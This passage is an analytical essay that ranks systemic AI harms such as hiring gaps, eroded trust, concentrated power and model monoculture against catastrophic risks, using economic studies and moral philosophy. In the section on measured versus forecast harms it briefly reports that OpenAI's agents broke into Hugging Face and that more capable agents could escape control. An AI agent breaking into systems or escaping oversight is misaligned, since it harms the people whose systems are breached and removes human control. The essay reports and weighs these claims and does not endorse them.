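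But labour's share was shrinking long before chatbots, and Barr attributes the decline to weaker bargaining power and market concentration as well as technology. The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI will speed it up. He says AI investment reduces demand for labour by crowding out investment in housing and factories, which employ far more people for the same money. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, predicts slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. His mechanism is credible, but the effect on wages is still a prediction.

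### Trust and information

AI could damage public trust by making convincing fakes and arguments easy to produce, which could lead people to believe false things. It could also lead people to doubt true things, because anyone caught on camera can now claim that the recording is fake. Researchers call this the *liar's dividend*. Testing for the two effects requires different evidence, and researchers have studied the first much more.

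Narayanan and Kapoor supplied some of the most cited evidence that AI fakes have mattered little so far. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, analyzed every case of AI use that *WIRED* had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In 19 of those, candidates or their supporters were apparently just trying to improve their campaign material. One candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes made without AI outnumbered AI-generated ones by seven to one in the American election.

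They explain these results by the demand for misinformation. People look for stories that fit what they already believe and are less sceptical when they find them, so a fake's success depends more on whether its audience already supports the message than on its quality. Additional fakes then compete for the same attention. Reporting from the time is broadly consistent with this. According to PolitiFact, AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. PolitiFact also describes a robocall imitating President Biden's voice, which a street magician said he made in 20 minutes for a dollar. Hiring an impersonator would also have been cheap, but probably more expensive than that, and the low price could matter more to someone who wants thousands of different recordings.

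The analysis covers only known cases, and the fakes that are hardest to detect are the most likely to be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the small number of cases might reflect either a small problem or an incomplete database. They also deliberately set aside the liar's dividend. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) has since challenged their emphasis on cost and distribution. Drawing on interviews with influencers, political consultants and other creators, it argues that creators often make their use of AI obvious because hiding it risks legal trouble and embarrassment. If so, deception has been rare partly because of these risks, and could become more common if they weakened. Obvious fakes can also do harm. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to have been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

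Deepfakes are also an old-fashioned use of AI because they broadcast one message to everyone, while a chatbot can argue with each person separately. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots argue better than skilled people. The team, mostly from Oxford University and the British government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

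The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After two sessions of coaching against the AI, the debaters still trailed by about 4 points. The AI's lead vanished when the researchers made it write messages as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Accuracy mattered less, as false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and participants could barely tell when a partner was making them.

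In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

These experiments were unusually good, with random assignment, expert opponents and real money, but the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted 2,782 people from the opinion experiments, a median of 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A two-point shift might still swing a close election, but only if campaigns could get many voters to spend 15 minutes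 arguing with a chatbot without pay.

The results are also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't obviously against one's interests, and nobody in the charity experiment could lose more than a pound.

The deepfake analysis does not outright contradict ranking eroded trust above catastrophe. Only four months separate it from the essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor listed lost trust and a polluted information supply among the systemic risks. A finding that AI fakes changed few votes in 2024 does not cover the liar's dividend, or people's reliance on chatbots that answer election questions wrongly, which the deepfake essay also mentions.

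Still, in that essay Kapoor and Narayanan blame polarisation and newspapers' lost revenue, and they warn that blaming technology distracts from both. If they are right, lost trust is a grave social problem to which AI has so far contributed little. Ranking it high as an AI risk, and not only as a social problem, means expecting AI's contribution to grow, yet they also argued there that better technology would not make election disinformation more effective. They may expect the growth to come by some other route, but they have given much less evidence for that. Neither they nor Hackenburg and colleagues measured trust itself, such as whether AI has made people less likely to believe the press or accept election results.

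### Concentrated power

AI could concentrate power in a handful of companies because few can afford the data, computing power and constant improvement that the best models need. Barr warned in his speech that this could give the leaders an advantage that smaller businesses struggle to match. A customer that has rebuilt its procedures around one supplier finds it expensive to leave, which economists call vendor lock-in, so the supplier can charge more. Leigh fears that a few providers could become toll roads for the whole economy. Narayanan also takes the danger seriously. His newsletter with Kapoor lists *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay he wrote with Akash Kapur on the risk that businesses will become locked in.

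So far the evidence for this harm is mostly an argument about where present conditions lead. Barr said that vigorous competition had kept access to AI fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. His warning applied only if a small number of firms came to dominate. Enormous investment isn't good evidence of market power, since companies may be spending so much because they feel threatened by one another. Market shares would be a better guide, but they can also mislead. A company with a fifth of the market may have more power than one with half, if its customers can't easily switch suppliers and the larger company's can. The most useful figures would be how much it costs customers to switch and whether prices rise once they have settled in.

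Power over public debate is at stake as well as money. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if AI out-argues experts, those who control the models could tilt public debates by choosing which positions the models argue for, even if everyone has equal access. They add that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals. Their experiments establish the models' persuasive ability but provide little evidence about which effect would be larger.

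States could gain power more directly. Governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance of their citizens, and some of those people leak or refuse. AI can do much of this work, so governments depend on fewer people's cooperation. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the reported use of Lavender in Gaza, which involved military targeting more than domestic surveillance. Such cases can show that a state used AI, but not how much AI added to the powers the state already had. In some cases, AI has also helped people avoid state repression. Kapoor and Narayanan found that journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not retaliate against real ones.

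Concentration among companies may also make it easier for a government to control what AI does. For example, if a government wanted every chatbot to avoid a certain scandal and three companies served nearly everyone, it would have to pressure only those three, and each might depend on it for contracts or permits. If 200 companies shared the market, some would probably refuse, and users could move to them. It is hard to count how often governments succeed, because a company that gives way quietly leaves little trace. Concentration also raises the separate questions of whether anyone could later take such power back and whether a few widely used models will make the same mistakes everywhere.

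### Harms that researchers have measured and harms they forecast

Several systemic harms are close to speculative in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor apply to misalignment. If Lambert and Schindler are right, AI may have had almost no effect on the hiring of beginners up to 2025, and better data could show this. The chance that AI will seriously erode trust, beyond what polarisation and failing newspapers would do anyway, might also be very small. A lasting monopoly in AI may never form if competition continues as Barr describes.

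Inequality and distrust are real, but AI's contribution to them is uncertain. For some decisions the cause hardly matters, since a government can help young people who can't find work without knowing whether chatbots or remote work is to blame. But while that is a reason to care about unemployment, it doesn't support a ranking of AI risks.

Catastrophic risks also have a measured part and a forecast part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the forecast is that more capable agents could escape control altogether. The hiring gap would only have to continue and spread to become a serious harm, whereas a takeover would require agents to succeed at things far beyond a break-in that OpenAI discovered within days. This evidence gives some reason to rank the hiring gap above catastrophic risks, although its cause is still an open question. The case for ranking eroded trust and a future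 AI monopoly above them is much weaker, because the measured part of each is small and the rest is a forecast about how people, companies and governments will behave.

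## The evidence on reliance on the same few models

Reliance on a few models could do harm even if the companies that own them never abuse their position. *Monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same variety. People worry that AI monoculture could cause a similarly sudden, widespread failure. They also worry about a less visible harm, that every employer or bank might reject the same person. Researchers have studied these repeated rejections much more, mostly in hiring.

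### The same people failing everywhere

*Outcome homogenization* means that the same people get bad results from every decision-maker they deal with. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gave the idea its first mathematical definition. Suppose that four employers each reject 30% of the same 1,000 applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all four reject a given applicant is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so about 8 people are rejected by all four. If they all use one model that gives each applicant the same answer every time, they reject the same 300 people.

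Each employer passes 700 applicants in both cases, so none could notice the difference in its own records. With the shared model, the same 700 people pass all four times and the other 300 never pass.

Real employers are never fully independent, because they judge the same people. As *Picking on the Same Person* points out, some people deserve rejection everywhere, such as someone who applies for lawyers' jobs without having passed the bar exam. A rate above 0.8% therefore doesn't show that a model has made mistakes. A shared model is worrying when it marks people down for something irrelevant, because every employer using it then repeats the error.

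### Why each firm can gain while all of them lose

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared model can fail to improve hiring overall even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong. In the paper's setup, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

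The table gives invented scores for the average quality of a firm's hire.

| Quality of a firm's hire (invented) | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 7.10 | 6.95 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.50 | 7.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 7.50 instead of 7.10 if the rival doesn't adopt the algorithm, and 7.00 instead of 6.95 if the rival does. So both firms adopt it and get 7.00 each, less than the 7.10 each would have had if neither had adopted it.

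The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. The 7.00, for example, could be the average of 8.0 when a firm chooses first and 6.0 when it chooses second. A firm that chooses second from the shared list gets the next name on it, even if the algorithm has overrated that person, whereas its own recruiters would have given it a fresh opinion. A rival that ranks candidates accurately is also more likely to have already taken the best one. Each firm considers its own gain from the algorithm but ignores the worse choice it leaves to the other.

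Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well using the algorithm or its own recruiters. The firm's recruiters would do better against a rival that also used recruiters, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms are therefore worse off when both use the algorithm than when neither does. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm strictly gains by adopting it, but both are still worse off than if neither had. If it is much more accurate, this loss disappears.

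The theorem shows that such losses are possible, and it holds only for some patterns of error. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, the hires are about 4% worse, and in another, with three firms, average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

Later theory has mostly been reassuring about the total loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded this loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve drastically when firms stop following the ranking naively. For instance, a firm that knows its rivals will all interview the top ten candidates might do better to interview the next ten.

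### Tests on applicants and résumés

The best evidence from real applicants comes from pymetrics, which screened job applicants for other firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and models trained on each employer's current staff decided whom to recommend. On average the models turned down about 42% of the applications for a position.

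Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If rejections had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42% implies that roughly 3% (0.42⁴) would have been rejected all four times. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which was also more than chance would predict. Few of these people were judged by exactly the same model twice. A more likely cause is that applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so different models judged them on the same performance.

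For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent some 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Those rejections closely matched the independent pattern, which they take as a sign that centralised screening may cause the excess. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, because the economists made the applicants equally appealing and so left the companies few differences to agree about. Real applicants differ, and even unconnected recruiters would tend to reject the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

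They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply for only a few of the jobs that exist. An applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The extra applications are a burden, especially for someone already out of work, but they are far from a permanent blacklist.

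Many employers now use language models to read résumés, but the pymetrics models were a different kind. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that advertised the same job and each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When all the employers used one model, three-quarters of the applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% still got none, whereas independent choices would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of the excluded résumés were presumably a poor fit for the job.

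Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, came closer to separating justified agreement from shared bias. They had ten language models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They kept one candidate's qualifications fixed and changed only the name and graduation date, to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference had been a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

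The raw models, which have only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. After *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, the figure was 17.3%. Most of the rise seems to reflect better judgment, because the post-trained models agreed more about skills and experience. But they excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications, a gap that merit can't explain. Bone and colleagues note that discrimination used to vary widely from one large American employer to another, so someone who met it in one place might escape it in another. Escaping it would be less likely if most employers relied on models like these.

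The experiment used short invented profiles and fairly small models, so the gap in real hiring could be much larger or smaller. Still, the result is better evidence of harm than a high rejection rate alone, because it identifies people whom the models treated worse for no good reason.

### What limited jobs change

Failing every screening test is different from ending up without a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if 1,000 people compete for 400 jobs and employers fill them all, 600 will go without, whatever method the employers use. When the first firm hires the person at the top of a shared ranking, the next firm hires the runner-up. Independent judgments can leave someone out too. If two firms have one job each and different favourites, a candidate both rank second gets neither. On this view, a shared model changes who goes without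 work but hardly affects how many do.

This seems mostly right for hiring, and it makes the 300 rejected applicants in the four-employer example look less alarming. But the argument depends on employers filling their vacancies, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that firms might all pursue the same few candidates and fail to hire anyone.

Some applicants may even gain when employers share a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each of 30 employers could hire one of 60 applicants. When all the employers used the same model, the people hired got jobs they liked better on average, because strong candidates received several offers and could choose. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if employers shared a model. That helps people who lack the time to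 apply widely. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best when they used the newest models from several companies, although those tended to make similar errors. Accuracy seems to have mattered more to their results than variety.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one algorithm may be easier to check for bias than the habits of hundreds of managers, who can share prejudices too, for example against people with foreign accents. In the pymetrics case, one company held all the records, so Bommasani and colleagues could test every position separately. They found that about 11% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants enough to meet the American standard for investigating discrimination. An earlier analysis by researchers at pymetrics had pooled all the positions, which hid the pattern. A central system makes a good audit possible, but someone still has to choose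 the right test, and the owner has to allow it.

Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the criticism that a shared system may stop learning. If a hiring platform ranks a good candidate low because the first few recruiters ignored her profile, later recruiters won't see her, and the platform won't discover its mistake. In their simulations, separate systems usually found good candidates more reliably than one ordinary shared system. A shared system that pooled all the information from the separate ones matched or beat them, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build it in practice, since it might mean collecting every hiring manager's opinion.

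The argument from limited jobs doesn't apply to services where there is room for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, since every jury could honour the same actor. A more serious case might be a fraud check that all banks share. If it wrongly flagged someone, she might be unable to open an account anywhere, and no one else would get an account in her place. Hedden and Raghavan argue that lending resembles hiring because lenders have a limited amount to lend, but they don't test this. Homogenization may therefore do the most damage outside hiring, where there is much less evidence.

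### Shared mistakes in other tasks

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random errors would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

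Some of this agreement is natural because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two students who miss the same exam question will often choose the same one. Forecasting errors can also be correlated for ordinary reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But any two sensible forecasters would be wrong together whenever something unlikely happened. If both gave an event a 20% chance and it occurred, they would miss by the same amount. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Comparing the correlation with the same figure for human experts would make it more informative.

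Written output also seems to be growing more alike, although the harm is harder to specify. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's answers do. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the model's settings didn't fix this. If students, journalists and civil servants all draft with such models, some unusual ideas may never get written down. But neither finding shows how much harm this would do.

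Shared mistakes matter more when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can catch deceptive AI, partly because people can use AI to help. That help is less useful if the AI checker and the system it tests have the same blind spots.

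### One flaw in many places

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raise monoculture as an objection to policies that leave powerful AI in few hands, though they don't include it in their list of systemic risks. When many products depend on one model, they write, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them. Their example is the worms of the 2000s, programs that copied themselves between computers and spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

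A failure can spread in this way without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and airlines had to cancel flights. Each customer had made a reasonable choice of security software, but many of their computers crashed on the same morning. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a milder example in hiring, where a long breakdown at one screening company could delay recruitment at thousands of employers.

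AI could make such failures worse by making them harder to notice. The CrowdStrike fault was obvious at once because computers stopped working, whereas a model that starts giving bad advice after an update might otherwise keep working normally. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used agents built on that model, many of them could act on the same error before anyone noticed. The worms and the outage are evidence about shared software in general, and extending that evidence to AI is a forecast, because no AI failure on this scale has happened.

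### Where monoculture belongs in the ranking

The evidence supports treating monoculture as a real but moderate harm. The measured effects are a gap of nearly six points between older and younger candidates in an artificial test, and some extra applications for people whom one company's models rated poorly. The theoretical losses in hiring quality are a few per cent at most in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. A shared model also seems to redistribute jobs more than it removes them, so it is hard to rank this harm as high as a lasting fall in young people's employment, if AI turns out to be causing one. But it is much clearer how monoculture does harm than how lost trust does, and the harm would probably grow if a few models came to make most decisions about loans, benefits and bank accounts.

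A high rank for reliance on the same few models would have to rest mainly on sudden failures, which complicates ranking systemic harms above catastrophic ones. A failure that stopped airlines and hospitals in many countries for a day would fall far short of Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, but it could easily pass the billion-dollar threshold in California's SB 53. Such reliance is therefore both a systemic harm, because it causes steady unfairness in ordinary times, and a catastrophic risk, because it can turn one error or attack into a disaster. Someone who ranks it high because of the rare disaster already gives weight to unlikely events with very large losses, and can't consistently dismiss an engineered pandemic just because it is unlikely.

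## The case from justice and the worst off

Many people who put present harms first do so because they think the people AI is already hurting have a stronger claim to help, or to compensation, than people who might die in a future catastrophe. They aren't comparing expected losses, so if they are right, the ranking might hold even if catastrophe were fairly likely.

### "Distraction" as a moral charge

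Critics who hold this view often call talk of extinction a distraction. This is partly the same empirical claim about attention that Mollick makes, but it is usually an accusation too. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that whatever the executives believe, their warnings are "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that they spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that company heads market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to regulate themselves, to avoid liability for faulty products under existing laws.

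The accusation combines several claims that don't all support the same ranking. One is that the victims of present harms are identifiable. The Indian Express' *How Anthropic CEO Amodei’s warning about ‘AI destroying humanity in the future’* cites a 2019 study of a program that many American hospitals used to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients before it recommended them for the same care, because it was trained on past spending and Black patients had less money to spend. The article also cites the people targeted with Lavender in Gaza.

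Victims of systemic harms can rarely be identified like this. A graduate who can't find a first job can't tell whether a chatbot, remote work or a better candidate is to blame. Identifiability is therefore a reason to put certain present wrongs first, but a poor reason to put inequality or lost trust first.

Another claim is that the victims of systemic harms never agreed to them. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, writes that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars, his share of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over their books. But nobody agreed to a risk of extinction either. Prospect reports that Coxon accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", which is also a complaint about consent.

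Gebru has also argued that the people who profit from AI aren't the ones it harms. In 2023 she compared the industry to a gold rush in which "the people making money are not the ones in the midst of it" (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*). Extinction is different, because the executives would die too. But they chose the gamble, and if it succeeded they would gain far more than others exposed to the same risk. A catastrophe with survivors might be no fairer than present harms. A severe pandemic, for example, would probably kill more people in crowded homes and poor hospitals than in rich suburbs.

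The best argument in the accusation is that preventing future harm does not excuse present wrongs. Suppose a factory poisons a village's well, and its owner refuses to pay compensation because the money would save more lives if he spent it on asteroid defence. Even if he is right, he still owes the villagers. In the same way, a company whose product discriminated against patients owes them a remedy however likely extinction is. Unlike most arguments for the ranking, this one does not depend on an estimate of probability.

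But this argument only ranks the obligations of whoever did the harm. A government or charity that didn't cause it still has to decide what to fund next. The argument also doesn't show that preventing extinction is optional for AI companies. If a company's own research endangers everyone, its duty not to harm people requires it to stop that research as well as address the harm it has already done.

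Some critics combine arguments from justice with doubts about the evidence for extinction risk. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, objects that a few large companies want to dictate the pace for everyone else, which she expects to make access to AI unequal. She also thinks extinction "largely" isn't a credible risk. If she thought it was, unequal access would be a drawback of slowing down, to weigh against the lives it might save. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also seems to rely on a judgment about the evidence. According to its *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to established methods of risk assessment.

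Others care most about who does the ranking. According to Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists believe industry insiders too readily and ignore their critics, and she wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' growing power. Gebru, as quoted in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, wants citizens to help decide what companies build and who answers for it. This is a good argument for a fairer procedure, but such a procedure might not put present harms first. In the survey The Nation cited, most American voters thought a threat to humanity's survival was at least somewhat likely.

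The philosopher Émile Torres and Gebru object to the vision of the future itself. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* they discuss their paper on a group of overlapping ideologies, including *longtermism*, the view that effects on the very distant future should guide many of today's decisions. Gebru says she wanted to study how eugenic thinking had influenced the people trying to build human-level AI. If it did influence them, that is a reason to ask whom they mean when they talk about humanity's future, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. People with none of these beliefs also fear that it could.

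Some politicians who share the critics' hostility to the companies put extinction first. Common Dreams reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants Congress to make reining in the leading laboratories its "top priority" and to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited scientists' fears of losing control of AI. Caring about corporate power and harm imposed without consent evidently doesn't require ranking catastrophe lower.

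### Extra weight for the worst off

A more precise argument starts from *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers often write it as

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where W is the value of an outcome, each w is one person's wellbeing over a whole life, and n is the number of people. The function g is concave, which means that it rises with wellbeing but rises more slowly the better off someone already is.

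The square root is a simple example. Raising someone from 4 to 9 adds √9 − √4 = 1.00, while raising someone from 49 to 54 adds √54 − √49, or about 0.35. Both people gain five units, but the poorer person's gain counts almost three times as much. Prioritarianism differs from a concern for equality as such, because making the richer person poorer without helping anyone would only lower W.

Many present harms fall on poor people, so concern for the worst off seems to favor putting those harms first. But extinction would also kill the poor, and it would take the most from the young, who have had the least of their lives. A child who dies at five is among the worst off in lifetime wellbeing, however rich her parents are. The figures in this table are invented.

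| Invented case | Lifetime wellbeing | Loss without extra weight | Loss with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs a poor clerk her job | 4 instead of 9 | 5 | 1.00 |
| AI costs a well-paid analyst his job | 49 instead of 54 | 5 | 0.35 |
| A child dies in a catastrophe | 4 instead of 49 | 45 | 5.00 |

Without extra weight for the worse off, the child's death is as bad as nine lost jobs, whoever loses them. With square-root weighting, it is as bad as five clerks' lost jobs or about fourteen analysts'. So prioritarianism makes job losses matter more relative to deaths when the workers are poor, and less when they are comfortable. The hiring gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured is largest in occupations that pay better than average, so prioritarian weighting might well move that harm down the list.

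A prioritarian could choose a function that curves more sharply and favours the poor even more. The clerk's loss would then be closer in badness to the child's, but never worse, because both end up at 4 and the child would otherwise have had more. Prioritarianism changes how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, but we would still need to estimate how many jobs and deaths are at stake and how likely those losses are.

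### When many small claims can't outweigh a grave one

Prioritarians still add up everyone's gains and losses. Another tradition in ethics limits this adding, and it offers a better argument for helping people in serious trouble now. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, introduces it with a case in which a train is heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make every passenger late. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are, even though enough small delays might add up to more total harm than one death.

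Opponents of adding up the delays argue that nobody would experience the combined delay as a single great harm, since each passenger is only slightly late. They also argue that setting minor inconveniences against the man's life seems disrespectful to him. They instead compare individual *claims*, and a person's claim is stronger the more a choice would affect that person's wellbeing.

Heikkinen (2022) distinguishes three positions on aggregation in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*. On a *fully aggregative* view, enough headaches can outweigh a death. On a *non-aggregative* view, the strongest individual claim always wins, so a rescuer should save one person from death even if ten others will then become severely disabled. On a *limited aggregation* view, also called partial aggregation, claims can add up against a graver one only if they are serious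 enough to be "relevant" to it, so ten severe disabilities can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can.

Curran applies this to AI with the example of a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for one of two things. The first is a medical treatment that would almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. The second is research on AI security for a country of 100 million people, who each face a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the same AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, which saves 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. Curran argues that anyone who limits aggregation should still tell Arthur to save the ten.

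She reaches this answer from two perspectives. *Ex ante*, before anyone knows what will happen, Arthur compares each person's prospects. Each patient would gain almost certain survival, while each citizen would avoid a one-in-two-million risk of being killed. To decide whether such small claims are relevant, Curran adapts an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. She asks whether someone could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would save another person from the larger one. Her example is Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road, where there is a very small chance that a car will hit and kill him. Most people think Harry must cross. If he can't refuse to take that risk to save the child, the citizens' tiny risks can't outweigh the patients' claims either.

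*Ex post*, Arthur looks at the people who would end up dead in each outcome. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one, so there is no outcome in which exactly 50 people die and their claims could outweigh those of the ten patients. Arthur is almost certain that his donation to the research would save nobody. Curran therefore multiplies each citizen's claim against death by the tiny difference the donation makes, and the claims are again too weak to count against the patients'. She accepts that 100 million separate risks would be different, since Arthur could then expect about 50 more people to survive.

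Heikkinen makes a similar argument about a donor with $1 million, who can give it directly to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research that has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Limiting aggregation favours the households. Heikkinen assumes that the research has more expected value, but not overwhelmingly more, because he thinks it implausible that one identified person should outrank any number of statistical lives.

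Critics raise the serious objection that Curran's reasoning also seems to count against preparing for natural disasters. Curran partly accepts this, and she thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit such preparation. She suggests that there may be no theory that both supports rescuing the man on the track and allows spending on protection against rare catastrophes. Heikkinen reports that limited aggregation runs into severe problems in cases involving risk or repeated choices, and he advises longtermists to argue against it instead of trying to accommodate it.

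Even if limited aggregation is correct, it favours helping patients who will die or families in extreme poverty, not reducing systemic harms in general. Many systemic harms are small for each person, such as slightly less reliable news or 15 extra job applications, and so resemble the passengers' delays. Someone who limits aggregation could rank a wrongly targeted family in Gaza far above a nationwide loss of trust, and should probably rank an engineered pandemic above it too if one is likely.

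### A 1% risk to everyone alive

Curran's risk is one in a million. Hubinger's estimate was far higher, and even a 1% risk would be 10,000 times Curran's. Suppose everyone alive has a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within ten years. Few people would take a headache pill with that chance of killing them, and the risk is grave for each person now, even without considering future generations.

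Harry's case also changes if one crossing in a hundred is fatal. Many people would then think he could refuse to cross, even though refusing would be hard to live with. Curran's reason for ignoring tiny risks no longer applies, and limited aggregation may allow the claims of 8 billion people to be added together, for a total of 80 million expected deaths. Someone who rejects all aggregation would still save one person from certain death first, because that is the strongest individual claim, but this position is much harder to accept when it leaves everyone else at substantial risk.

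Curran would point out that the strength of each person's claim depends on how much an action reduces their risk. If Arthur's donation lowers the chance from 1% to 0.9999%, each person gains one chance in a million, and the patients still come first. If limited aggregation is correct, this seems right for a small donor. But a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system, or a government deciding whether to allow it, may be able to prevent most of the 1% risk. In that case, each person's claim rests on a reduction of nearly one in a hundred.

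The same problem arises when many small efforts add up. Suppose 10,000 safety measures each lower the chance by one in a million. If each is judged separately, the ten patients take priority every time. Yet together the measures would remove the 1% risk, and everyone alive would have good reason to want them. A government that evaluates each measure separately could therefore reject a programme it would approve as a whole. Judging the programme as a whole seems more reasonable, in which case limited aggregation gives much less support to neglecting catastrophe than Arthur's choice suggests.

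### Living people and future generations

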